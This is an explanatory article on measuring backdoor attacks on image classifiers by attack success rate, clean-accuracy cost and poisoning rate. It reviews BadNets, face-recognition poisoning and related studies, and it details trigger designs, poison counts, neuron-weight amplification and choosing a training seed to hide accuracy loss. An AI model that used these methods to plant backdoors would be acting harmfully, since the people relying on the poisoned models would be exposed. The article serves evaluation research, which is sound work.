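# Measuring backdoor attacks on image classifiers by attack success rate, clean-accuracy cost and poisoning rate

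## The three measurements and how they are calculated

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a hidden signal is present. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), traces the first such attack on deep neural networks to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Much of the research since then concerns image classifiers. Researchers score attacks on them with three numbers: how often the signal produces the attacker's answer, how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary images, and what share of the training images the attacker altered.

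An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "frog". Developers train it on a large collection of labelled images, called the training set, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts its internal parameters until its labels mostly match those in the set. They then check it on a test set of images that were not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

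An image classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the training labels, whether or not its developers intended it to. Suppose an attacker takes a few hundred training images, pastes a small checkerboard square into the corner of each, and labels them all "horse". The model will probably learn to associate the square with "horse", because that is the easiest way to fit those images. It will then still classify a picture of a truck as a truck, but will classify the same picture as a horse if the square is added to its corner. The square is the trigger, "horse" is the target class, and the learned association between them is the backdoor. In a more dangerous example, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign model in which the trigger was a sticker on a stop sign and the target class was a speed-limit sign.

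That recipe is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label. Anyone who looks at one of the altered images will see a truck labelled "horse". In a clean-label attack the poisoned images keep labels that look correct, which normally means that the attacker adds the trigger only to real horses. This is much harder to do. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a model can already recognise a correctly labelled horse from its shape, so there is little reason for it to learn the square as well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* that on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a patch attack with changed labels succeeded 99.3 percent of the time when 1 percent of the training set was poisoned. With correct labels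 it succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, even with ten times as many poisoned images.

### The formulas

Let t be the target class, x a test image, y its true label and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. Let f be the classifier trained on the poisoned data and g a classifier trained in the same way on clean data.

- Attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t ]
- Clean-accuracy cost = accuracy of g − accuracy of f, both on test images without the trigger, in percentage points
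- Poisoning rate = M / N, where M is the number of poisoned training images and N the number of all training images

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, as Tsipras and colleagues define it. It measures how useful the backdoor is to the attacker. For example, someone who wants a stop sign misread on one particular occasion has little use for a trigger that works one time in five.

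Clean-accuracy cost indicates how likely a backdoor is to survive ordinary testing. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues (their assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants), the user tests a delivered model on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a required level. Those images carry no trigger, so the test can expose a backdoor only through its side effects on ordinary images. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), a paper on text classifiers, accordingly treats clean accuracy as a measure of stealth at the level of the model.

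The poisoning rate mainly indicates how much of the training set the attacker must be able to write to. It also affects stealth, at least for dirty-label attacks. If a reviewer looks at 100 training images picked at random, the chance that none is poisoned is about 37 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and about 1 in 38,000 at a rate of 10 percent.

The poisoning rate is a real constraint only when the attacker supplies nothing but data. Li and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which the victim downloads a dataset, hires an outside platform to do the training, or downloads a finished model. A malicious platform or model supplier can poison as much as it likes, because the victim never inspects the training data.

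### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images in each class. The example here is an invented attack on CIFAR-10 with "horse" as the target class.

The attacker replaces 500 training images with poisoned ones. The poisoning rate is 500 / 50,000, or 1 percent.

To measure the attack success rate, the experimenter excludes the 1,000 test images of horses, adds the trigger to the other 9,000, and counts how many of those the model labels "horse". If the count is 8,940, the attack success rate is 8,940 / 9,000, or 99.3 percent.

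A model trained on the untouched data classifies 94.5 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, and the backdoored model classifies 94.3 percent correctly, so the clean-accuracy cost is 0.2 percentage points. This is a net difference of 20 images in 10,000, small enough that sampling error or random variation between training runs could account for it.

### How definitions move the numbers

All of these figures shift if the experimenter counts differently, and experimenters do count differently.

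The example left out the horses because a triggered picture of a horse that the model labels "horse" is a correct answer, not a successful attack. Not every definition makes this exclusion. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) defines the success rate over any triggered test image, and Li and colleagues' definition has no exclusion either. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that some papers leave out images that already belong to the target class, which implies that others keep them in. Leaving them out is the better practice, and recent work such as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026) does so. *SAGE* uses the same 9,000 images as the example above for its CIFAR-10 figures.

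The reason is easiest to see with a model that has no backdoor. Suppose it is right 94.5 percent of the time in every class, spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, and does not react to the trigger. It labels 945 of the 1,000 horses "horse", along with 55 of the other 9,000 images. If all 10,000 images are counted, its attack success rate is 10 percent even though nobody attacked it. With two classes, it would be 50 percent.

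*DHBE* (2023), a paper on removing backdoors, by contrast counts only non-target images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. The table applies these different rules to the unpoisoned model just described and to the backdoored model from the worked example, assuming that the backdoored model labels all triggered horses "horse" and is equally accurate in every class.

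| Rule for counting success | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-target images only | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| All triggered images | 10.0% | 99.4% |
| Non-target images classified correctly without the trigger | 0% | 99.3% to 100% |
| Non-target images, minus the unpoisoned model's rate | 0 points | 98.7 points |

Including the horse images hardly changes a success rate near 100 percent, but it inflates lower ones. A true rate of 50 percent becomes 55, and a true rate near zero becomes about 10. This matters for weak attacks and for claims that a defence has lowered a backdoor's success rate.

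Some attacks need a different denominator. If the attacker only wants the model to classify trucks as horses, the rate is calculated over the 1,000 test images of trucks. Huang and colleagues let the attacker pick any class as the target at test time, so for most of their results they compute a rate for each target class and report the average. When Tsipras and colleagues train with a faint version of the trigger, they also measure success with the full-strength version, because an attacker may not need to hide the trigger once the model is in use. A single model can therefore have two valid attack success rates, one for each trigger strength.

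A more serious problem is that some triggers fool even models without a backdoor. An attacker can compute a faint change to an image's pixels that pushes an existing classifier towards a chosen label. If the attacker uses such a change as the trigger, part of the measured success does not come from the poisoned data. The remedy is to measure the baseline trigger rate by applying the attack success rate formula to the clean model g instead of f.

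Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a dirty-label attack, a single target class and a poisoning rate of 1 percent. They trained two clean models from different random starting points, used one to compute the pixel changes and tested them on the other. The computed trigger sent 74.82 percent of images to the target class on this clean model. A plain patch in the style of *BadNets* did so for 0.52 percent, which is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. After poisoning, the rates were 99.91 percent for the computed trigger and 99.87 percent for the patch. Poisoning therefore added about 25 percentage points for the computed trigger and more than 99 for the patch, even though their final attack success rates were nearly the same.

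*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes subtracting the trigger's success rate on a clean model from its success rate on the poisoned one. The paper, which studies text classifiers, calls the result the "attack success rate difference". It found that the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications in the stealthy attacks it examined. The difference is a fair measure of what the poisoning achieved but a poor measure of what the attacker ends up with, since a misclassified image is equally useful to the attacker whether or not the poisoning caused it. The computed trigger, for example, started at 74.82 percent, so it could gain at most 25.18 points, and it gained 25.09.

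Reporting both the backdoored model's rate and the clean model's rate seems better than reporting only the difference. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) reports both for models that learn from unlabelled images by filling in hidden parts. The baseline was useful there because it showed that an existing attack, which places one trigger on each poisoned image, scored only 2.83 points above the clean model on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues suspect that the training method, which hides 75 percent of each image in one of their models, often hid the trigger too. The attack reached 98.89 percent with nine copies of the trigger spread over the image.

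Clean-accuracy cost also needs a reference point. Li and colleagues define "benign accuracy" as the accuracy of the backdoored model, which means little without the clean model's accuracy for comparison. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a software platform for comparing attacks, uses the difference between the two and calls it the clean accuracy drop. "Clean accuracy" usually means the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images, but Shen and colleagues' tables use it for the clean model's accuracy and use "test accuracy" for the backdoored model's. The drop can be negative. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the clean model scored 94.32 percent and a poisoned one 94.42, which is more likely noise than a benefit of poisoning.

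The main ambiguity in the poisoning rate is whether the attacker adds images or replaces them. Gu and colleagues make backdoored copies of a fraction of the training images and add them to the set. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, so adding 6,000 poisoned copies gives a rate of 6,000 / 66,000, or 9.1 percent. Huang and colleagues replace the originals with the poisoned images, and replacing 6,000 of 60,000 gives 10 percent. Adding copies equal to a fraction r of the original set produces a poisoning rate of r / (1 + r). The difference between the two methods is trivial when r is 1 percent (0.99 against 1 percent) and large when r is 50 percent (33 against 50 percent).

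The two procedures also produce different training sets. Adding poisoned copies keeps every original image with its correct label, so the training set contains the same digit with and without the trigger. Replacing original images with poisoned ones removes 6,000 clean examples.

Clean-label papers often report the poisoning rate as a share of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is ten times the share of the whole training set. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on speech classifiers, reports the poison count (the number of poisoned samples) instead of a percentage, because the percentage varies with the size of the dataset.

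### Why all three have to appear together

It is easy to do well on any two of the measures by giving up the remaining one.

If an attacker replaced the trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a program that labels every image "horse", the attack success rate would be 100 percent and the poisoning rate would be zero, because no training data was changed. But the program would be right only on the 1,000 test images of horses. Accuracy would fall from 94.5 to 10 percent, and the first person to test the program would reject it.

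An attacker could make a triggered copy of every training image, label all 50,000 copies "horse" and add them to the set. The trigger should work almost every time, and accuracy should hold up well because the originals remain in the set with their correct labels. But the poisoning rate would be 50 percent. An attacker with that much control over the data would hardly need a subtle attack, and even a careless glance at the dataset would reveal that half the images have a square in the corner and the label "horse". Milder versions appear in the literature. The physical-world study, which used real objects as triggers for face recognition, reports success rates of 98 to 100 percent for several of them, but at a poisoning rate of 25 percent.

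An attack can score well on clean accuracy and poisoning rate even when it fails. One method that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was a multi-target version of an attack that slightly warps the image. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, it did not reduce clean accuracy, but its attack success rate was only 5.62 percent.

A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate while leaving the model with poor clean accuracy. In the experiments in *SAGE*, a rival defence called FLARE had the lowest attack success rate on three of four attacks, but it left models with a clean accuracy between 46 and 55 percent.

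*TrojanZoo* combines two of the measures into one by plotting attack success rate against clean accuracy drop and taking the area under the curve. Its reasoning is that an attacker can often raise the success rate by accepting a larger drop in clean accuracy, or reduce the drop by accepting a lower success rate. The area does not account for the poisoning rate, so an attack that poisons half the dataset could still score very well.

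### The conventional bar

By custom, a strong result is an attack success rate above 99 percent, a clean-accuracy cost of a fraction of a percentage point and a poisoning rate under a few percent. The invented CIFAR-10 attack meets all three thresholds. They are informal, inferred from how researchers describe results and which settings they choose. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls a success rate above 99 percent very high, gives the usual poisoning rate as several percent or even less than 1 percent, and considers 11 percent already high. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common poisoning rates were 1 and 5 percent. They also criticise the field for having no standardised set of metrics or names for them. A poisoning rate of 10 percent is not unusual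 either, since it is the default in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, according to *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024).

The accuracy threshold is the vaguest, because authors tend to write "negligible" without defining it. Huang and colleagues summarise their clean-label results, at 10 percent poison, as a high success rate with negligible loss of accuracy on four datasets. The losses range from 0.06 to 0.91 percentage points, and the success rates range from 92 percent on CIFAR-10 down to 24 percent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their attacker can target any of those 200 classes, so 24 percent is far above chance, though still far below 99 percent.

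The threshold also does not rank attacks that fail to meet it. Shen and colleagues report an attack on CIFAR-10 that succeeded 89.37 percent of the time with 50 poisoned images, or 0.1 percent of the training set. Its success rate is below the threshold, but an attacker who can insert only 50 images might well prefer it to an attack that reaches 99.9 percent and needs 500.

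## BadNets and accuracy as an acceptance test

*BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, examines outsourced training. In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors, so many users paid a cloud provider to do it. In the paper's threat model, a customer sends the provider a training set and specifies the network's number of layers, the size of each and the functions that connect them. The provider returns the trained parameters, and the customer accepts the network only if its accuracy on her held-out images is at least a*. This threshold might come from her knowledge of the field, a contract, or the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself.

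A malicious provider can do almost anything else. It can add images to the training set with whatever labels it likes, alter the settings of the training algorithm, or write the parameters by hand. It cannot change the architecture, because the customer specified it, and it never sees her held-out images. Its problem is then to

- make the attack success rate as high as possible,
- subject to clean accuracy ≥ a* on the customer's held-out images.

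The attacker needs clean accuracy to reach a* but gains nothing by exceeding it. If honest training would give 94.5 percent and the customer asks for 92, the provider can lose up to 2.5 points to the backdoor and still meet the requirement. The customer will struggle to measure the actual clean-accuracy cost because she would need a clean model for comparison, which she cannot train herself.

An experiment with Swedish traffic signs gives some idea of how much this slack helps an attacker. The victim downloaded a backdoored classifier of US signs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, correctly classified 72.7 percent of ordinary Swedish signs and 70.2 percent of signs with the trigger. The backdoored network scored 74.9 and 61.6 percent. (The attacker wanted any wrong answer, so lower accuracy on triggered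 signs meant a more successful attack.) Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor k before the victim's retraining. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1 percent at k = 20 and 30.8 percent at k = 100, while clean accuracy fell to 68.3 and 59.4 percent. A customer who required 72 percent clean accuracy would have rejected both strengthened versions, but one who required only 68 percent would have accepted the k = 20 version, which misclassified more than half of the triggered signs.

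Unlike an outsider who can only submit images, the provider faces no direct limit on the poisoning rate and need not use poisoned images at all. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks, one of which edits the parameters of a finished model. Gu and colleagues do not state the poisoning rate for most of their results. Their provider is limited only indirectly, because too much poison lowers clean accuracy, which the customer measures.

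### Ninety attacks on handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST and a small network that labelled 99.5 percent of clean digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in the clean images, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor.

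BadNets tested 90 attacks with the single-pixel trigger, one for each ordered pair of different digits, so making the network read a triggered 3 as an 8 and a triggered 8 as a 3 were separate attacks. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the clean network, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. The error on triggered images, counted against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09 percent, so the attack success rate was at least 99.91 percent.

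That worst case came from the attack that turned 1s into 5s. The MNIST test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1, so 0.09 percent is one image. Gu and colleagues report lower rates for the other 89 attacks. Every other digit has fewer test images, so a single failure in any of those attacks would have given a rate of at least 0.09 percent. They apparently had no failures.

BadNets also describes an "all-to-all" backdoor, which makes the network label each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a triggered 3 is labeled a 4. This is harder because the network has to detect the trigger and also recognize the digit. If it mistakes a smudged 4 for a 9, it will probably get the triggered version wrong too. The backdoored network's error was 0.56 percent on triggered images and 0.48 percent on clean ones. The clean network's error on clean images was 0.50 percent, so on 10,000 test images the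 backdoored network made about 48 mistakes and the clean one about 50.

Finally, BadNets varied the share of triggered images in the training set. As the share rose, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. A malicious provider would therefore add triggered images until clean accuracy fell close to a*. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10 percent of the training set. That is well above the conventional few percent, but this attacker had no reason to keep the share low.

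### What the average hides

The traffic-sign experiments used a network that finds regions of a photograph that might contain a sign and then classifies each region. The dataset held 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. For each trigger, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify stop signs bearing that trigger as speed-limit signs. The table gives the results in percent.

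| | Clean network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Attack success rate | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

In their introduction, Gu and colleagues say that the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 percent, with the yellow Post-it note as their example. On average, this holds for the yellow square, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and for the flower, whose network did slightly better than the clean one. It does not hold for the bomb, which lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. It also fails with every trigger on speed-limit signs, the target class, where accuracy fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12.0 with the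 bomb and 3.6 with the flower.

The averages fit a weighting of roughly 30 percent stop signs, 23 percent speed-limit signs and 47 percent warning signs, presumably the mix in the test set. With those weights, lower accuracy on speed-limit signs reduced the yellow-square network's average by 1.2 points and lower accuracy on stop signs reduced it by 0.6, but higher accuracy on warning signs, which the attack does not involve, raised it by 1.1. In the flower network, the gain on warning signs more than offset the loss. The average hides a loss in one class more as the number of classes grows. With 100 equally common classes, the target class could lose 20 points of accuracy and the average would fall by only 0.2.

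Gu and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell in the target class. One possibility is that the poisoned training set contained stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, which made the speed-limit class harder to learn. A customer could catch such a drop by setting an accuracy threshold for each class. A threshold of 84 percent would have rejected the yellow-square and bomb networks but accepted the flower network, which misread 93.7 percent of stop signs bearing its trigger.

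There is no baseline for how often a clean network reads triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but a second experiment sets an upper limit. It used the yellow square again, to make the backdoored network give any wrong answer, and Gu and colleagues also tested the clean network on the triggered signs. The clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. It classified 81.3 percent of triggered stop signs correctly, so it can have read at most 18.7 percent of them as speed-limit signs. Poisoning therefore accounts for at least 71.6 of the 90.3 points in the table. The backdoored network in the second experiment classified only 1.3 percent of triggered signs correctly, and its clean accuracy was 86.4 percent. Gu and colleagues call that "only marginally lower" than the clean network's 90.0 percent, but a loss of 3.6 points would fail most acceptance tests with a serious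 threshold.

### How precisely a test can measure a small cost

The largest drop in clean accuracy across the 90 attacks on digit classifiers is 0.17 percentage points, or 17 images out of 10,000. Judging whether this drop is real requires knowing how much the figure would vary by chance, which can affect it in two ways.

One is the choice of test images. If a model's true accuracy is p and the experimenter tests it on n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

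SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error comes from the binomial distribution and is 0.07 points, or 7 images, for an accuracy of 99.5 percent on 10,000 images. If two models are tested on separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is about 0.11 points. A difference of 0.17 points is then about 1.6 standard errors. That would be weak evidence from a single comparison, and this difference was the largest of 90. On CIFAR-10, at an accuracy of 94.5 percent, the standard error is 0.23 points for one model and 0.32 for a difference. The invented CIFAR-10 attack's 0.2-point loss of clean accuracy is smaller than both.

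These standard errors are usually too large, because researchers test both models on the same images. The difference in errors comes only from the d images that exactly one model gets right. If the two models are equally good, its standard error is about √d images. A gap of 17 errors could come from as few as 17 such images, with a standard error of about 4, or from as many as 117, with a standard error of about 11. The loss of accuracy is almost certainly real if d is 17, but could easily be noise if d is 117. Gu and colleagues do not report d.

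Per-class figures are much less precise because each class has fewer test images. If a fifth of the US traffic-sign photographs served as the test set, with one sign in each, about 390 test photographs would show speed-limit signs. The standard error of a difference between two networks would then be about 2.5 points. The bomb network's loss of 12.0 points is far too large to be chance. The yellow-square network's loss of 5.4 points is borderline, and the flower network's loss of 3.6 could be noise. All three networks lost accuracy on this class, but each was compared with the same clean network, which may have scored high by chance.

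The other source of chance is training. A network starts from random parameter values and sees its training images in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The mean accuracy was 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

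This standard deviation is smaller than the 0.23 points that the binomial formula gives, because the formula treats every image as equally hard. In reality nearly every run gets the easy images right and the hardest ones wrong, so neither kind adds much variation. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a mistake on one image makes a mistake on another no more likely, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

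(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For Jordan's networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured one.

Hardly any of this variation comes from some networks being better than others. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole population of similar images has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between seeds. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set were just 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half.

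An attacker who publishes a model for download often knows which public test set people will use, and could train 20 backdoored networks from different seeds and release the one that scores best on it. With a standard deviation of 0.149 points, that network would score about 0.28 points above the average of the 20, which is enough to hide a 0.2-point drop in clean accuracy. A provider who cannot see the customer's held-out images cannot select a seed this way.

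### How many runs a cost of 0.2 points needs

If a researcher trains r clean models and r backdoored ones, each with its own seed, and compares their average clean accuracies, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/r), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With Jordan's figure for σ and one run of each, the standard error is 0.21 points, so a single pair of models cannot establish a 0.2-point drop in clean accuracy.

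Five runs of each bring the standard error down to 0.094 points. An observed difference of 0.2 is then just over two standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. But a real cost of 0.2 will not always show up as 0.2, and with five runs of each it would pass the test only a little more than half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the researcher needs

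r = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / 0.2² ≈ 8.7

That means nine runs of each kind, or ten if the researcher must estimate σ from the same runs. The calculation assumes that backdoored models vary as much as clean ones. It also applies only to accuracy on this test set, because extra runs average out randomness in training but not the error that comes from the test set's limited size.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier measurement by Picard on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, in which 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. At that level, four runs of each kind would be enough. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which does not study backdoors, reports standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points over three seeds on a related dataset.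 At 0.38, the researcher would need 57 runs of each kind. Three seeds were too few to separate two of that paper's variants, which differed by 0.10 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.62 to +0.82.

Attack success rates also depend on the seed. Tajalli and colleagues trained most of their models once, then repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. For three of the attacks, clean accuracy and attack success rate both varied by less than 0.5 points. That variation is small for a success rate, but too large to confirm a 0.2-point drop in clean accuracy. For the fourth attack, which warps the image slightly, the success rate ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 percent, so a single run could have made it look mediocre or excellent. Abad and colleagues recommend that evaluations of defences always include repeated runs and report their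 spread, which seems just as important for evaluations of attacks.

### Near-perfect scores on easy data

A small trigger and a 5 percent poisoning rate can be enough for a high attack success rate on simple images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested three classifiers much simpler than a neural network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of clothing. The trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and the experimenters poisoned 5, 10 or 20 percent of 8,000 training images. Across the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and poisoning rate, the attack success rate ranged from 96.67 to 100 percent.

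Logistic regression is easy to backdoor because it scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the corner is dark in all clean images, as it is in MNIST, the model can weight the nine trigger pixels heavily towards the target class without changing how it classifies clean images. The linear support vector machine also uses weighted sums. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a tree needs to test only one corner pixel to separate most triggered images from clean ones. Clothing probably fills more of the frame than digits do, which may be why logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST had the lowest attack success rate.

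The clean-accuracy costs ranged from −0.15 to 3.30 points. The tests used only 2,000 images and one fixed seed, and 17 of the 18 costs are smaller than one standard error of a difference between two models on separate test sets. The exception is the 3.30 points that the support vector machine lost on Fashion-MNIST at a 20 percent poisoning rate. Even when the attack succeeded on all of about 1,800 triggered images, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 600.

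A test this easy is still useful for finding attacks that do not work. If a visible patch with changed labels fails on MNIST at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the code probably has a bug. But the test does little to show which of two working attacks is better, or which classifier is more vulnerable. On MNIST, the attack success rate against the random forest was 100 percent at all three poisoning rates, so quadrupling the poison made no visible difference. Against the support vector machine, whose clean accuracy was only 84.0 percent, the success rate was still above 99.5 percent.

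The attack success rate falls when the experimenter uses less poison and harder images. Tajalli and colleagues tried a plain patch attack on four datasets of colour photographs. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the attack succeeded at least 99.97 percent of the time on all four. At 0.3 percent, its success rate was 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but it fell to 94.04 percent on Tiny ImageNet and 86.7 percent on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

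## Face recognition backdoored with 5 or 50 images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only slip a few images into someone else's training set, and is therefore much weaker than the provider in *BadNets*. In their main example, a company trains a face recognition system to replace employees' badges, and the attacker wants the system to mistake them for a colleague with access to more rooms.

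This attacker does not know the network's architecture or parameters, cannot see the other training images, and can add only a small number of images. Companies often have an in-house team that collects and labels data, and the limit reflects how many images one corrupt team member or an intruder could add unnoticed, from a few to a few dozen. Chen and colleagues say that earlier poisoning work mostly assumed a much larger share, such as 20 percent of the training set. With 600,000 clean images, reaching 20 percent would mean adding 150,000 more.

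A drop in clean accuracy would not necessarily stop such a large attack, so an insider is limited mainly by how many images they can add before someone notices. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) attacked the checks that tell a live face from a fake one. In many tests, the error rate stayed low until about 60 percent of the training data was poisoned.

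*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) considers such attacks far from feasible, because attackers often know little about the system and cannot change the data behind a pretrained model. This objection is fair if the company buys a finished model and only registers its employees' photographs, but weaker if the company trains on its own data. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) still identifies internal adversaries as a serious risk for face recognition.

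### One photograph as the trigger

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch to identify the person in each frame. Without poisoning, it identified the person correctly in 97.83 percent of test images. They made the poisoned images from frames held out of the training and test sets, so the attacker never saw the victim's data. But those frames came from the same collection, and probably often from the same videos, so they resembled the victim's data much more closely than a real outsider's images would.

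The simplest attack by Chen and colleagues uses a single photograph as the trigger, which they call the "key". The attacker picks a photograph of one person, makes five copies with random noise, and labels them all with another person's name. The noise changes each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. After training, they tested the model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The attack success rate was 100 percent in all ten runs of the experiment.

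Five images in 600,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.0008 percent. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50 to 97.85 percent, which is between a loss of 0.33 percentage points and a gain of 0.02. With 12,830 test images, 10 per person, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.18 points if they are tested on separate images. Even the largest loss is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning reduces clean accuracy.

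The noise is meant to stand in for differences between cameras, but a new photograph of the same person would differ far more in pose and lighting. The 100 percent success rate shows that a network can memorise one picture from five near-duplicates, but not that the person in the picture could walk up to a door and be recognised as someone else.

### A shared pattern as the trigger

For that purpose a pattern is more useful, because anyone can add it to their own face. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of applying one:

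- They blended a picture of Hello Kitty or random coloured noise into the whole image. A blend of 20 percent means that each pixel is 20 percent pattern and 80 percent face.
- They pasted a picture of glasses over the eyes.
- They pasted the glasses at 20 percent strength in the poisoned images and at full strength in the test images, so that someone reviewing the training set would hardly see them.

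They also attacked VGG-Face, a larger network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million clean photographs. Here the victim retrained only the last layer on the poisoned set. The table gives results for both networks, with poisoning rates calculated as a share of 600,000 images.

| Network and trigger | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID, noise, 20% blend in training and 50% in testing | 115 | 0.019% | 97.43% |
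| DeepID, Hello Kitty, 2% blend in training and 20% in testing | 115 | 0.019% | 83.00% |
| DeepID, medium purple sunglasses | 57 | 0.0095% | about 90% |
| DeepID, medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 | 0.0095% | above 90% |
| DeepID, large black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 0.0095% | 7.25% |
| DeepID, medium black-framed glasses, faint in training | 115 | 0.019% | 22.13% |
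| VGG-Face, noise, 20% blend in training and 50% in testing | 11 | 0.0018% | 99.86% |
| VGG-Face, medium purple sunglasses | 230 | 0.038% | 93.13% |
| VGG-Face, medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | 1,154 | 0.19% | 95.12% |

The paper bases its claim that around 50 images are enough on the 57 images, and 50 would be a poisoning rate of 0.008 percent. The claim holds only for some triggers. Making the sunglasses faint enough to hide from reviewers barely weakened the attack on DeepID, but thin black frames at the same faint strength needed about ten times as many images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair of faint glasses they tried on DeepID succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

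Pretraining on clean data did not reliably protect VGG-Face either. Backdooring it with the sunglasses took more poisoned images than backdooring DeepID did, but the noise pattern took only 11.

Attack success depends as much on the trigger's strength at test time as on the number of poisoned images. The DeepID network in the first row assigned 97.43 percent of images to the target person when the trigger was blended in at 50 percent, 53.74 percent at 20 percent and 1.83 percent at 10 percent.

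With glasses as the trigger, DeepID's clean accuracy stayed between 97.50 and 98.00 percent. The largest loss in the blending experiments came from 1,154 images with a 2 percent Hello Kitty blend, which lowered accuracy to 95.59 percent. The same number of images with a 5 percent blend left it at 97.22 percent. The 2 percent blend probably lowered accuracy more because a face with so faint a blend looks almost exactly like a clean face, so the network has trouble learning different names for the two.

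The poison counts of 57, 115, 577 and 1,154 are 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of 115,470, rounded down. That is the number of images the network saw in each pass through the data, with 90 chosen at random for each person. The average person has about 470 images, so 57 poisoned ones would supply about 10 of the 90 images seen under the target's name. For someone with only 100 images, they would supply about 33. An insider could therefore have the same poisoned images seen about three times as often by targeting a colleague with few images in the dataset.

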